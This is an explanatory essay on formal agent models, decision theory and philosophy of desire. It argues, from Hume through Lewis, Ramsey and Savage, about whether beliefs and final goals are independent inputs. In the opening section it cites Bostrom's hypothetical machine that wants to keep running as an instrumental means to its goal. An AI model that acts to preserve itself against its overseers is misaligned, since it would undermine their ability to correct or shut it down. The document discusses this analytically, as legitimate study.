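# How formal agent models made world knowledge and final goals independent inputs

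## What it means for knowledge and goals to be separate inputs

A formal model of a rational agent describes mathematically how the agent chooses what to do. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written many such models over the past century, and most share a design. A fixed rule takes two inputs, the agent's beliefs about the world and its final goals, and produces a choice. A modeller can therefore change either input without changing the other. But people have meant several different things by calling the inputs independent, and some of those things do not follow from this design.

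### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a delivery robot. In the most general models, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, receives an observation, and acts again. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a policy maps a history to probabilities for the next action, and the environment maps a history and an action to probabilities for what the agent perceives next.

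Few agents know how their environment really works. Instead, they have a world model, a representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. The term is now used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In the older formal work, a world model is usually a probability function, which gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers for a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1.

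A utility function does the corresponding job for wants, giving each outcome, or each complete history, a number for how much the agent wants it. "Wants" means only that here, so a robot with no inner life can want a dry parcel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every number or adding fifty to each changes no choice. The numbers do determine how the gaps between outcomes compare in size.

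Utility functions describe final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The machine would have a reason to keep itself running, because it can't count once it stops. Its survival would be an instrumental goal, something it wants only as a means. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs by definition. If the machine learned that a better counter would take over, it would lose that reason to survive. The question of whether knowledge and goals are independent therefore concerns only final goals.

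### Probability times utility

The rule that joins the two inputs is to choose the action with the highest sum of probability times utility. Let s stand for a possible state of the world, P(s) for the probability the agent gives it, and u(a, s) for the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

with the sum running over all the states.

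Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through open streets or a longer one through a covered arcade. It assigns rain a probability of 0.3. Its final goal is to keep its parcel dry, scored from 0 (soaked) to 10 (completely dry). The arcade is always slightly damp, so the covered route scores 8. The short route scores 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot takes the covered route because its expected utility is higher.

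If the probability of rain drops to 0.1 and the scores stay the same, the short route's expected score rises to 9, and the robot takes it. If the probability is 0.3 again, subtracting every score from 10 gives the robot the opposite goal, a wet parcel. The covered route now scores 2, and the short route scores 0 if dry and 10 in rain, for an expected score of 3. The robot takes the short route again.

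| Probability of rain | Final goal | Covered route | Short route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Dry parcel | 8 | 7 | Covered |
| 0.1 | Dry parcel | 8 | 9 | Short |
| 0.3 | Wet parcel | 2 | 3 | Short |
| 0.1 | Wet parcel | 2 | 1 | Covered |

Each change altered only one input. Under either goal, the choice flips at a rain probability of 0.2, and the goal determines the direction of the flip.

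The score of 8 for a slightly damp parcel means that the robot is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of a bone-dry parcel and a 0.2 chance of a soaked one, because 0.8 × 10 is also 8.

For an agent that acts many times, the same rule ranks whole policies. Under a policy π, each history h has probability P(h | π), and the policy's expected utility is the sum of P(h | π) × u(h) over all histories. The world model supplies P, the final goal supplies u, and neither is defined in terms of the other.

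### Four senses of independence

Formal models were later used as evidence for the view that a system could know everything and still have any values at all. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argued for a version of what Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. How far a model supports the view depends on which of four kinds of independence it has, which varies between models.

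The weakest kind of separation is having separate terms, which means only that the modeller writes beliefs and goals in different places in the formula, as with P and u above. An agent can lack even this and still act well. Kim and Lee describe one, AIQI, that keeps no model of its environment. It uses its own history to predict how much reward (a number it receives at each step) will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally tries one at random. Kim and Lee proved that, for any margin, AIQI has settings under which it eventually performs within that margin of the best possible, provided that the true pattern of returns is among the hypotheses it starts with. A robot that worked this way would learn the totals 8 and 7 without separately estimating the chance of rain. If its owner then stopped caring about dryness and wanted speed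 instead, the robot could not tell from those totals which route was faster, and would have to learn new ones from further deliveries. A robot with a separate world model that covered travel times could work out the new totals at once.

Free combination, meaning that any beliefs can go with any final goal, is a stronger property than having separate terms for the two. A formula can have separate terms and still give no finite value for some pairs of beliefs and goals. For example, if an endless list of possible worlds has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, each probability times its utility is 1, so the expected utility, which is the sum of these products, grows without limit.

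De Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that an agent can be unable to rank its options if it considers a very wide range of environments and its utility has no upper limit. The agent in the proof gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, with a computable lower bound on each probability. Its utility function is computable and depends on what the agent perceives. Infinitely many of these environments have utilities large enough to outweigh their low probabilities, so the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The simplest fix de Blanc suggests is to bound utility, which works but excludes some goals.

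Free combination can also fail in a different way, even when the agent knows its environment completely. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which only the first use of a certain action is rewarded, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent takes it at step t. The agent gets 1/2 for acting at step 2, 9/10 for acting at step 10, and nothing if it never acts. Waiting one more step would always increase the reward, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy does exist when the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have an arbitrarily small effect on utility. In their model, then, free combination holds for a very wide class of goals and fails for some outside it. Someone designing a delivery robot is unlikely to encounter these exceptions, but a claim about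 all possible goals has to account for them.

Independent formation holds when the way an agent acquires its beliefs does not depend on its goals, or the reverse. Having separate terms does not guarantee this either, since the formula takes P and u as given, however the agent acquired them. If the dry-parcel robot can consult a perfect forecast before it sets out, it will take the covered route on wet days, scoring 8, and the short one on dry days, scoring 10, for an average of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. Without the forecast it scores 8, so the forecast is worth up to 1.4 points to it. The forecast is worth nothing to a robot that cares only about speed, which takes the short route in any weather. If consulting the forecast lowers the score by one point, only the first robot will do it. The two robots can therefore start with identical beliefs and learn by identical rules, yet end up with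 different knowledge because their goals differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general principle that seeking evidence is itself an action, and is worth choosing when its expected utility exceeds that of deciding on the evidence already in hand.

In that case the goal affects only what the robot looks at. In people, wants can distort beliefs more directly. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, cites a literature on motivated beliefs in which people overestimate their own skill or the chances of political events they would like to see. An economist can still model such a person with separate functions for beliefs and wants, even though the wants have already influenced the beliefs.

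The last sense is recoverability, which means that an observer can work out both an agent's beliefs and its goals from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes how an agent's world model, goal and policy are related. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inferring a goal from behaviour usually starts from a policy and a world model. The paper proves that one can also extract an approximate world model from the policy and goals of an agent that performs well on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks, and that the extracted model is more accurate the better the agent performs. The policy itself contains this information, so the agent need not have a separate term for it. But each of these three methods starts with two of the items known, while recoverability requires working out both beliefs and goals from the policy alone.

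Separate terms are not enough for that, because different pairs of inputs can produce the same choices. In the table, the robot takes the short route both when it wants a dry parcel and thinks rain unlikely, and when it wants a wet parcel and thinks rain somewhat more likely. An observer could tell those two robots apart by, for instance, offering each a direct choice between a wet parcel and a dry one. Other pairs of inputs cannot be told apart however many choices the observer sees, a difficulty that Tsakas traces back to the early days of decision theory.

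We can change the original dry-parcel robot's probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing its behavior if we multiply its utilities in rain by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and its utilities in dry weather by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The covered route now scores 4.8 in rain and 11.2 in dry weather, for an expected utility of 8. The short route scores 0 and 14, for an expected utility of 7. These match the original expected utilities, and the same would hold for any other route. A robot that thinks rain has probability 0.3 will therefore always behave like one that thinks it has probability 0.5 but cares less about its parcels on rainy days.

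Economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world, which rules out the second robot. That assumption is often false. In Tsakas's main example, a woman's paralysed husband may or may not recover, and money is worth more to her if he does. Her willingness to bet on his recovery therefore depends on both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would value the winnings. Tsakas proposes also asking her about something else, such as whether her husband received a new drug or a placebo in a trial. Once she knows the state of his health, she has no stake in which one he received. As long as the drug has some bearing on recovery, her beliefs about it, conditional on each state of health, determine her belief about the recovery. Tsakas acknowledges that this replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend.

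All of this assumes that the agent reasons well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption, which makes goals even harder to infer from behaviour. A robot that takes the covered route may want a dry parcel and pick the higher total, 8 over 7. Or it may want a wet parcel and, through some defect in its planning, pick the lower total, 2 over 3. Since the wet scores mirror the dry ones, the two robots would choose the same route at every probability of rain. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any goal, some method of planning would produce that behaviour from that goal. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse pairings, because a pairing with the goal reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, and some degenerate pairings are simpler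 still. To infer the robot's goal, an observer therefore has to assume something about how it plans or what it values, and can't get that assumption from watching it deliver parcels, however many deliveries they see.

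## Belief and desire in philosophy, from 1739

The division between what an agent believes and what it wants is older than the mathematics that now expresses it. Its best-known source is *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume began publishing in 1739. In a short section called *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason cannot fight with passion, by which he meant any want or emotion, including very mild ones. He complained that moral philosophers mostly describe such a fight, in which a good person lets reason win.

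### Hume's two claims

Hume held that reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and learns from experience what causes what. Neither activity moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up an account to find out what sum will clear a debt, and would not bother if he did not care about clearing it. Likewise, someone who is indifferent to both a cause and its effect has no use for knowing that they are connected. Reason therefore directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Hume inferred that reason cannot stop an impulse either, since only a contrary impulse could do that.

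Hume then argued from the nature of passions. He took "contrary to reason" to mean in conflict with the truth. A belief represents things as being a certain way and is false if they are otherwise, but a passion such as anger can't be false, because it no more represents anything than a person's height does. A passion can count as unreasonable only because of a false belief that comes with it, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist or chooses a means that will not work. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it once he learns that it isn't. Hume held that without such a false belief, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

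Hume thought that when people feel their reason overcome a temptation, they are feeling a calm passion, such as kindness to children or the love of life, which disturbs the mind so little that they mistake it for reasoning.

The claim that belief alone never motivates, which philosophers now call the Humean theory of motivation, is separate from the claim that no final preference is contrary to reason. Only the second claim gives free combination, the property that any beliefs can go with any final goal. Suppose that every action needs a desire behind it, but reason requires anyone who understands what suffering is to want less of it. The Humean theory of motivation would then be true, but an agent that understood suffering and did not mind it would still be irrational. Michael Smith, the theory's best-known modern defender, writes in a passage quoted in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire,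 Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that Humeans need not deny that reason requires certain beliefs and desires to go together.

Hume's claim about preferences concerns only what reason forbids, so it does not imply that every kind of mind could exist. He traced human passions to instinct and to the prospect of pleasure and pain, which would hardly produce every possible goal. He also thought that people's beliefs influence their desires. Sandis (2009) points to an earlier part of the *Treatise* where Hume says that believing in a thing makes the idea of it affect the passions much as perceiving it would.

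### Direction of fit

Hume's remark that a passion copies nothing hints at what a desire is but doesn't define it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a more useful picture in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical, but if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the shopping, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire.

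Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues that every motivating reason contains a desire. Motivating reasons are the psychological states that explain why someone acted, whether or not they had any good reason to. Acting for a reason means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, which is a desire. The beliefs in a motivating reason are only about how to get what the desire is for.

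Smith also turned the picture into a definition. Someone who believes that a door is shut tends to lose the belief on seeing it open, while someone who wants it shut tends to keep wanting that and to shut it. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, found exceptions to both tendencies. A religious believer may grant that the evil in the world makes it look as if God does not exist, and still believe just as firmly. A fair-weather fan stops wanting the San Francisco 49ers to win when they begin to lose. Smith could try to rule out the first exception by counting only perceptions that the person accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief, so the definition of belief would be circular.

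The objection counts against using direction of fit to define belief and desire. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that beliefs and desires differ, which Sobel and Copp do not dispute. A modeller who represents beliefs with a probability function P and desires with a separate utility function u needs only that difference.

### Can a belief move someone by itself?

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), granted that a desire is present whenever someone acts intentionally, but denied that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, just come over people. People reach others by thinking, and Nagel called these motivated desires. For example, a woman who has just eaten goes out to buy food because she realises that the shops will be shut tomorrow. We can say that she wants to provide for tomorrow's hunger, but on Nagel's view she wants this because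 she sees that she has a reason to do it, so her reasoning produces the desire rather than starting from it.

According to Wiest's *Why Cannot My Beliefs Fit?* (2007), Smith answered that a belief cannot embody a goal, so the explanation must include a desire. That seems to miss the point, since Nagel agrees that there is a desire and asks where it came from. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), published the same year as Smith's answer, that Smith had neither identified the central issue nor settled it. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, meets Nagel more directly by adding the principle that reasoning can change someone's desires only if a desire was among its premises. On this account, the woman must already have had a standing desire for her own future comfort. It is hard to think of an observation that would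 decide between the two accounts. The difference matters because, if Nagel is right, an agent that reasoned well about its own future would come to care about it, whatever it cared about before.

John McDowell went further in papers of the late 1970s. He argued that when a kind person notices that a friend is lonely, the way they see it already settles what to do. Someone who knows the same facts and feels no pull has not quite seen what the kind person sees. On this view, we don't have to add a desire to explain why only one of them acts. The obvious difficulty is that a swindler may read a lonely person's state of mind more accurately than a kind neighbour does, and use it. McDowell's defenders have to explain what the swindler still fails to understand, without just saying that he doesn't care.

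If McDowell is right, the kind person is in a single state that is both a belief and a desire, which philosophers call a "besire". Smith's definition rules out a besire only if the belief and the desire have the same content, because nothing can both vanish and persist in response to the same perception. The kind person believes that visiting the friend would be good, and wants to visit. These contents are different, and seeing that nobody has visited yet gives the person no reason to drop either state. A more serious objection is that someone can have the belief without the desire. A depressed person may still believe that the visit would be good but have no wish to go, which suggests that the belief and the desire were separate states from the start.

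A defender can make the weaker claim that rational people want things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. David Lewis tried to prove that this is impossible.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), starts with a case that an opponent of Hume might offer. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe it would be good to hire the better philosopher. The opponent might say that a belief has defeated your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that wanting the best available candidate is still a desire, though a cold one.

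The opponent can accept that and say that the cold desire is the belief about what is good, or necessarily accompanies it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis considered this equivalent to saying that some states are both belief and desire. If the view were correct, the two-input model would have one input too many, because one could infer an agent's desires from its probabilities, provided those probabilities covered propositions about what is good.

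Lewis's original proof is algebraic and rather long, and he published a simpler one in 1996. Let A be any proposition, and let A° (he pronounced it "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. P(A°) is the probability the agent assigns to A°, and V(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simpler proof runs as follows.

1. Desire as belief: V(A) = P(A°), for every A and whatever the agent has learned.
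2. If the agent learns that A is true, its desire for A must therefore become P(A° | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true.
3. Invariance: learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
4. It follows that P(A° | A) = P(A°). The truth of A must have no bearing on whether A is good.
5. Ordinary learning can destroy that equality, even if the agent starts with it.

To illustrate the last step, let A be "the department hired Meane". A colleague who missed the vote gives A a probability of 1/2, gives the proposition that hiring Meane would be good a probability of 1/2, and treats the two as independent. Someone reliable then tells the colleague that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false, and the probability of each of the other three possibilities rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

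| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired Meane, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired Meane, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did not hire Meane, though it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did not hire Meane, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that hiring Meane is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability given that the department did hire Meane is still 1/2. If desire as belief is true, the colleague now desires the hire to degree 2/3, but would desire it to degree 1/2 on hearing that it had happened. This violates invariance, under which hearing the news can't change how much the colleague desires the hire. The colleague could avoid the conflict only by ignoring the evidence, and Lewis thought that saving a theory of desire didn't justify giving up the standard rule for learning.

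### Does learning that something is true change how much one wants it?

Most of the dispute since has been about Invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. He argued that a fully detailed possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so its value can't depend on the agent's opinions. In his example, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer agonies forever. Lewis says that this would be good, and that his actual opinion of pain only makes him think the case wildly improbable. If each detailed possibility has a fixed value, learning A doesn't change the average over the A-possibilities.

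Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Jeffrey's values instead measure how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose the hire is worth 10 to someone and no hire is worth 0. If they think the hire has a probability of 0.5, they expect 5, so news of the hire is worth the remaining 5. At a probability of 0.9 they expect 9, so the same news is worth only 1. Once they are certain of the hire, it is worth 0 because it is no longer news. On this measure, the hire's value depends on its probability, so Invariance is false.

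Schwarz, on the other hand, derives Invariance from Jeffrey's own account. The two sides disagree about whether to reset the zero of the scale after learning. Without a reset, the hire in the example is worth 10 throughout. Resetting the zero of a utility scale makes no difference to what the agent chooses, so it seems odd that a thesis about reason and desire should depend on it. Resetting is also awkward for anyone who wants to keep desire as belief, because the agent's confidence that the hire was good would have to sink to the neutral level as soon as the agent was sure that it had happened. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this consequence and attribute it to the scale. The agent's ranking of possible worlds from better to worse need not change.

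Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate facts from values. In their model, a possible world pairs a complete factual state with a complete evaluative one, and the probability of the pair is assumed to be the product of the two probabilities. Learning a fact then never changes the agent's beliefs about what is good, so desire as belief and Invariance can both hold for factual propositions. The evidence that causes trouble in Lewis's argument, "A is true or A is good", combines a factual proposition with an evaluative one. Bradley and List add that we should not expect Invariance where facts and values are correlated. For example, someone who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump may hope that the high jump counts for more in judging an athlete, and may hope the opposite on learning that they will sprint well.

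The construction requires assuming that facts are no evidence about values. This assumption fails if the colleague trusts the department's judgement, because the news that it hired Meane is then some evidence that hiring Meane was good.

### Who shares the standard of goodness?

In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), Price removed the contradiction by changing the equation so that the desire for A equals P(A° | A), the probability that A is good given that A is true. In the table, this probability is 1/2 both before and after the evidence, and learning A has no further effect because the formula already supposes A.

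Lewis replied, as Campbell (2017) reconstructs it in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, that Price's equation is a different doctrine. It makes an agent's desire for A equal to the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then pursue the same ultimate good. Campbell separates two claims a follower of Hume might make: that an agent's beliefs do not fix its desires, and that equally rational agents with the same starting beliefs and evidence can still value different things. Price's equation contradicts the first claim. It contradicts the second only if everyone has the same standard of goodness, and Campbell argues that nothing in the equation requires that.

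Campbell seems to be right about this. If we assign a utility of 1 to every possibility that meets the agent's standard and 0 to every other, Price's formula becomes an ordinary average of utilities. A standard that varies from one agent to the next is therefore a utility function. Any beliefs can still be combined with any desires, and the two remain separate inputs.

Hájek and Pettit use a similar freedom to avoid Lewis's proof, which holds the proposition A° fixed while the probabilities change. If "A is good" means something like "I approve of A", the proposition can change with the speaker's state of mind, and the proof no longer applies. Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it too easy a victory. This reading also makes moral disagreement puzzling, since one person's report of approval doesn't contradict another's report of disapproval. Hájek and Pettit think that people who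 assume their minds work alike could still treat such a difference as a sign that someone has gone wrong.

The original equation also has a fault unrelated to learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You give a probability of 0.9 to the proposition that saving Ann would be good, and 0.95 to the proposition that saving both would be good. On Lewis's equation, saving both is then barely more desirable than saving Ann alone. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so they can't measure how good something is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which allows for degrees. He thought that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, showed that Broome's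 proposal also conflicts, except in trivial cases, with three other conditions that look reasonable.

None of this establishes free combination. The biggest threat to it is the view that there is a single objective good and every rational agent wants things based on how likely they are to bring about that good. According to Campbell, Lewis called that view comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it.

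### What the formal models kept

Later modellers kept the basic structure of Hume's psychology, in which desires set an agent's goals and beliefs guide how it pursues them. An agent can make a mistake in reasoning about how to reach its goals, but having strange goals is not itself a mistake. Modellers also kept a version of the claim that belief alone never motivates. If every outcome has the same utility, every action has the same expected utility, and the agent has no reason to choose one action over another, however much it knows.

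Formal agent models left out the question of what a desire is. A utility function does not distinguish a desire felt with emotion from one felt without it, or a desire that someone reasoned their way to from one that arose without reasoning. The models also required an agent's preferences to be consistent, which Hume never did. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea may have no false beliefs, but no utility function can represent those preferences.

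The models' largest omission is beliefs about what is good. In most of them, the agent assigns probabilities to rain, prices or the positions of pieces on a board, but not to propositions like A°. This prevents Lewis's contradiction, but it also makes it impossible to state Nagel's and McDowell's suggestions in these models. A delivery robot whose world model contains only weather and routes could learn everything in it without finding a reason to want something else, because its designer gave the model no way to represent one.

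## Decision theory gives beliefs and desires separate functions, from 1926

Hume separated belief from desire without offering a way to measure either. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to measure both in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Whether someone accepts a bet on rain depends both on how strongly they believe it will rain and on how much they want the prize. Ramsey therefore looked for a series of choices that would separate the belief from the desire.

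### Ramsey's method

As Richard Bradley explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004), Ramsey started with gambles that give one thing if a proposition is true and another if it is false. He needed a proposition that the agent considers as likely as not and that is "ethically neutral", meaning that its truth makes no difference to the agent in itself. He could use gambles on that proposition to measure the agent's desires, and then use those desires to work out the agent's other beliefs.

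Applied to a delivery robot that wants a dry parcel, the method runs as follows.

1. The robot prefers a dry parcel to a soaked one, but does not care whether it gets the dry one on heads and the soaked one on tails or the other way round. If the coin is ethically neutral, the robot must consider heads and tails equally likely.
2. A soaked parcel scores 0 and a dry one 10. A damp parcel that the robot likes exactly as much as the coin gamble therefore scores 5. A coin gamble between that parcel and a dry one locates the score of 7.5, and further gambles fill in the scale.
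3. The short route is itself a gamble, with a dry parcel if the weather stays fine and a soaked one if it rains. If the robot likes it exactly as much as a guaranteed parcel that scores 7, it gives fine weather a probability of 7/10.

In general, if an agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A if q is true and C if it is false, then

P(q) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

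Ramsey at first gave subjective probability a psychological reading. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note he wrote in 1929, he gave up that reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The difference matters if more than one probability fits the same choices, because only on the psychological reading does one of them have to be right.

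### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

The American statistician Leonard Savage published a later theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it had much more influence than Ramsey's, possibly because Ramsey never fully proved that his method works.

Savage divided every decision into three parts. States are the features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, such as the weather. Outcomes are what finally matters to the agent, such as the condition of a parcel. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so the short route is the function that assigns a dry parcel to fine weather and a soaked one to rain. The agent has beliefs about states and desires for outcomes. The expected utility of an act f is

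U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

The general formula for expected utility uses u(a, s), which lets the value of an act depend on the state in any way, but in Savage's formula the state affects that value only through the outcome it leads to.

Savage did not assume that agents follow this formula. He started with an agent's preferences between acts and imposed six axioms on them:

- **P1.** The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
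- **P2, the Sure Thing Principle.** If two acts have the same outcome in some event (a set of states), changing that shared outcome does not change which act the agent prefers.
- **P3, State Neutrality.** Learning which event has occurred does not change how the agent ranks outcomes.
- **P4.** If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would still do so with a different prize.
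- **P5.** The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- **P6.** Adding a very good or very bad outcome to an act does not reverse a preference if the agent considers the outcome improbable enough.

He proved that if the preferences satisfy these axioms, a probability function P and a utility function u exist such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. P is unique, and u is unique except for its unit and zero point.

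The proof first recovers beliefs. Savage defined "the agent considers rain more likely than snow" to mean that the agent would rather stake a good prize on rain than on snow. P3 ensures that the prize is worth having in either event, and P4 ensures that the comparison doesn't depend on which prize the observer picks. P6 requires events of arbitrarily small probability, such as a specific result of a long run of coin tosses, so that the comparisons determine exact probabilities. Savage could then obtain the utilities from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved for lotteries with known chances.

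Someone who doesn't care about anything might still think rain more likely than snow, but would have no preference between the two bets. Under Savage's definition, this person has no such belief. That seems to be a good reason not to define belief by preference, but it doesn't affect the theorem, because P5 excludes such people.

Real people often violate P2. The French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version with 100 tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Suppose the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options now pay nothing. The choice is then between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the $2,500 tickets. Only the part shared by both options has changed,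 so switching violates P2. If the outcomes are described only as amounts of money, no probability and utility functions fit both choices.

### What the axioms assume

P3 is plausible only if the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. Lemonade is nicer on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", not just "lemonade". But Savage's agent must have preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes, including one that gives the agent lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Describing outcomes in more detail makes P3 easier to accept but adds more of these impossible acts.

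P2 also requires that the agent's acts not affect which state is actual. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't treat their lifespan as a state, because smoking affects it. They could instead use their body's propensity to react to smoke as the state. But before recovering any of the agent's beliefs, whoever sets up the model must already know which things the agent believes it can't affect.

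A deeper problem remains even if the agent satisfies every axiom. We saw that a robot that gives rain a probability of 0.3 behaves exactly like one that gives it 0.5 but cares less about parcels on rainy days. The trick is general. Let p be the probabilities in Savage's theorem and let q be any others that give every state some chance. Then

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s))

for every act f. Multiplying a state's probability by some factor and dividing its utilities by the same factor leaves every expected utility, and therefore every choice, as it was.

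P3 and P4 do not rule this out, although they do exclude some agents, such as a robot that wants dry parcels in fine weather and wet ones in rain. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the axioms are conditions on preferences, and both pairs of functions represent the same preferences. If those preferences satisfy the axioms, they do so under either description. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention and says that no observation of choices could refute it.

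*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) gives an example where neither version of the convention looks more natural. Tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays a dollar if a different one of these rates occurs. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state, it must consider the three rates equally likely.

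The same agent must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen if the first rate holds, 125 yen if the second does and 150 yen if the third does, because each sum buys exactly one dollar. If a yen is worth the same in every state, and the value of a prize is proportional to the number of yen, the agent accepts a smaller prize on the first rate because it considers that rate more likely. Its probabilities for the three rates must then be in the proportions 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150.

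| Yen per dollar | Equally good prizes | Probability if dollars have constant value | Probability if yen have constant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 or 100 yen | 1/3 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | $1 or 125 yen | 1/3 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | $1 or 150 yen | 1/3 | 0.2703 |

An observer can use either column to predict the agent's bets, but can't tell from the bets which column is right. The bets are therefore not enough to work out what the agent expects the exchange rate to be.

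Ramsey's method has the same gap. The robot's indifference between the two coin gambles would also fit a probability of 1/3 for heads if every outcome were worth twice as much to the robot after heads as after tails. Ramsey excluded this by assuming the coin was ethically neutral, which Baccelli regards as assuming the problem away.

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, proved that without P4, Savage's other axioms still let an observer represent preferences by adding up the values of what happens in different events. But each value combines how likely the event is with how much the outcome matters there, and the axioms provide no way to separate the two. The agent can still take account of new information, so learning doesn't seem to require separate terms for probability and utility.

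### Can more choices settle the matter?

Tsakas proposes recovering the missing probabilities by asking about a related event in which the agent has no stake. Karni's approach is to study agents that can influence what happens. In his model, a person may see the result of a blood test, chooses an action such as a diet, and takes out insurance, which is in effect a bet on their own health. Illness may change how much they value money.

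Karni looks for an insurance policy whose payments leave the person equally well off whether or not they fall ill. Someone with this policy has no stake in staying healthy, so although they may find one diet more pleasant than another, news from a blood test won't change how strongly they prefer it. An observer can detect that pattern and then use the policy as the fixed standard of value that neither dollars nor yen provided. Given Karni's axioms, the probabilities are then unique. The method requires such a policy to exist, which is doubtful when the possible effects include death.

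Karni also shows why this matters in practice, citing work on insurance which finds that an insurer can describe a client's present preferences correctly and still be wrong about the probabilities the client assigns. When new information arrives, the insurer may then mispredict the client's preferences and offer a policy that the client accepts but that creates the wrong incentives.

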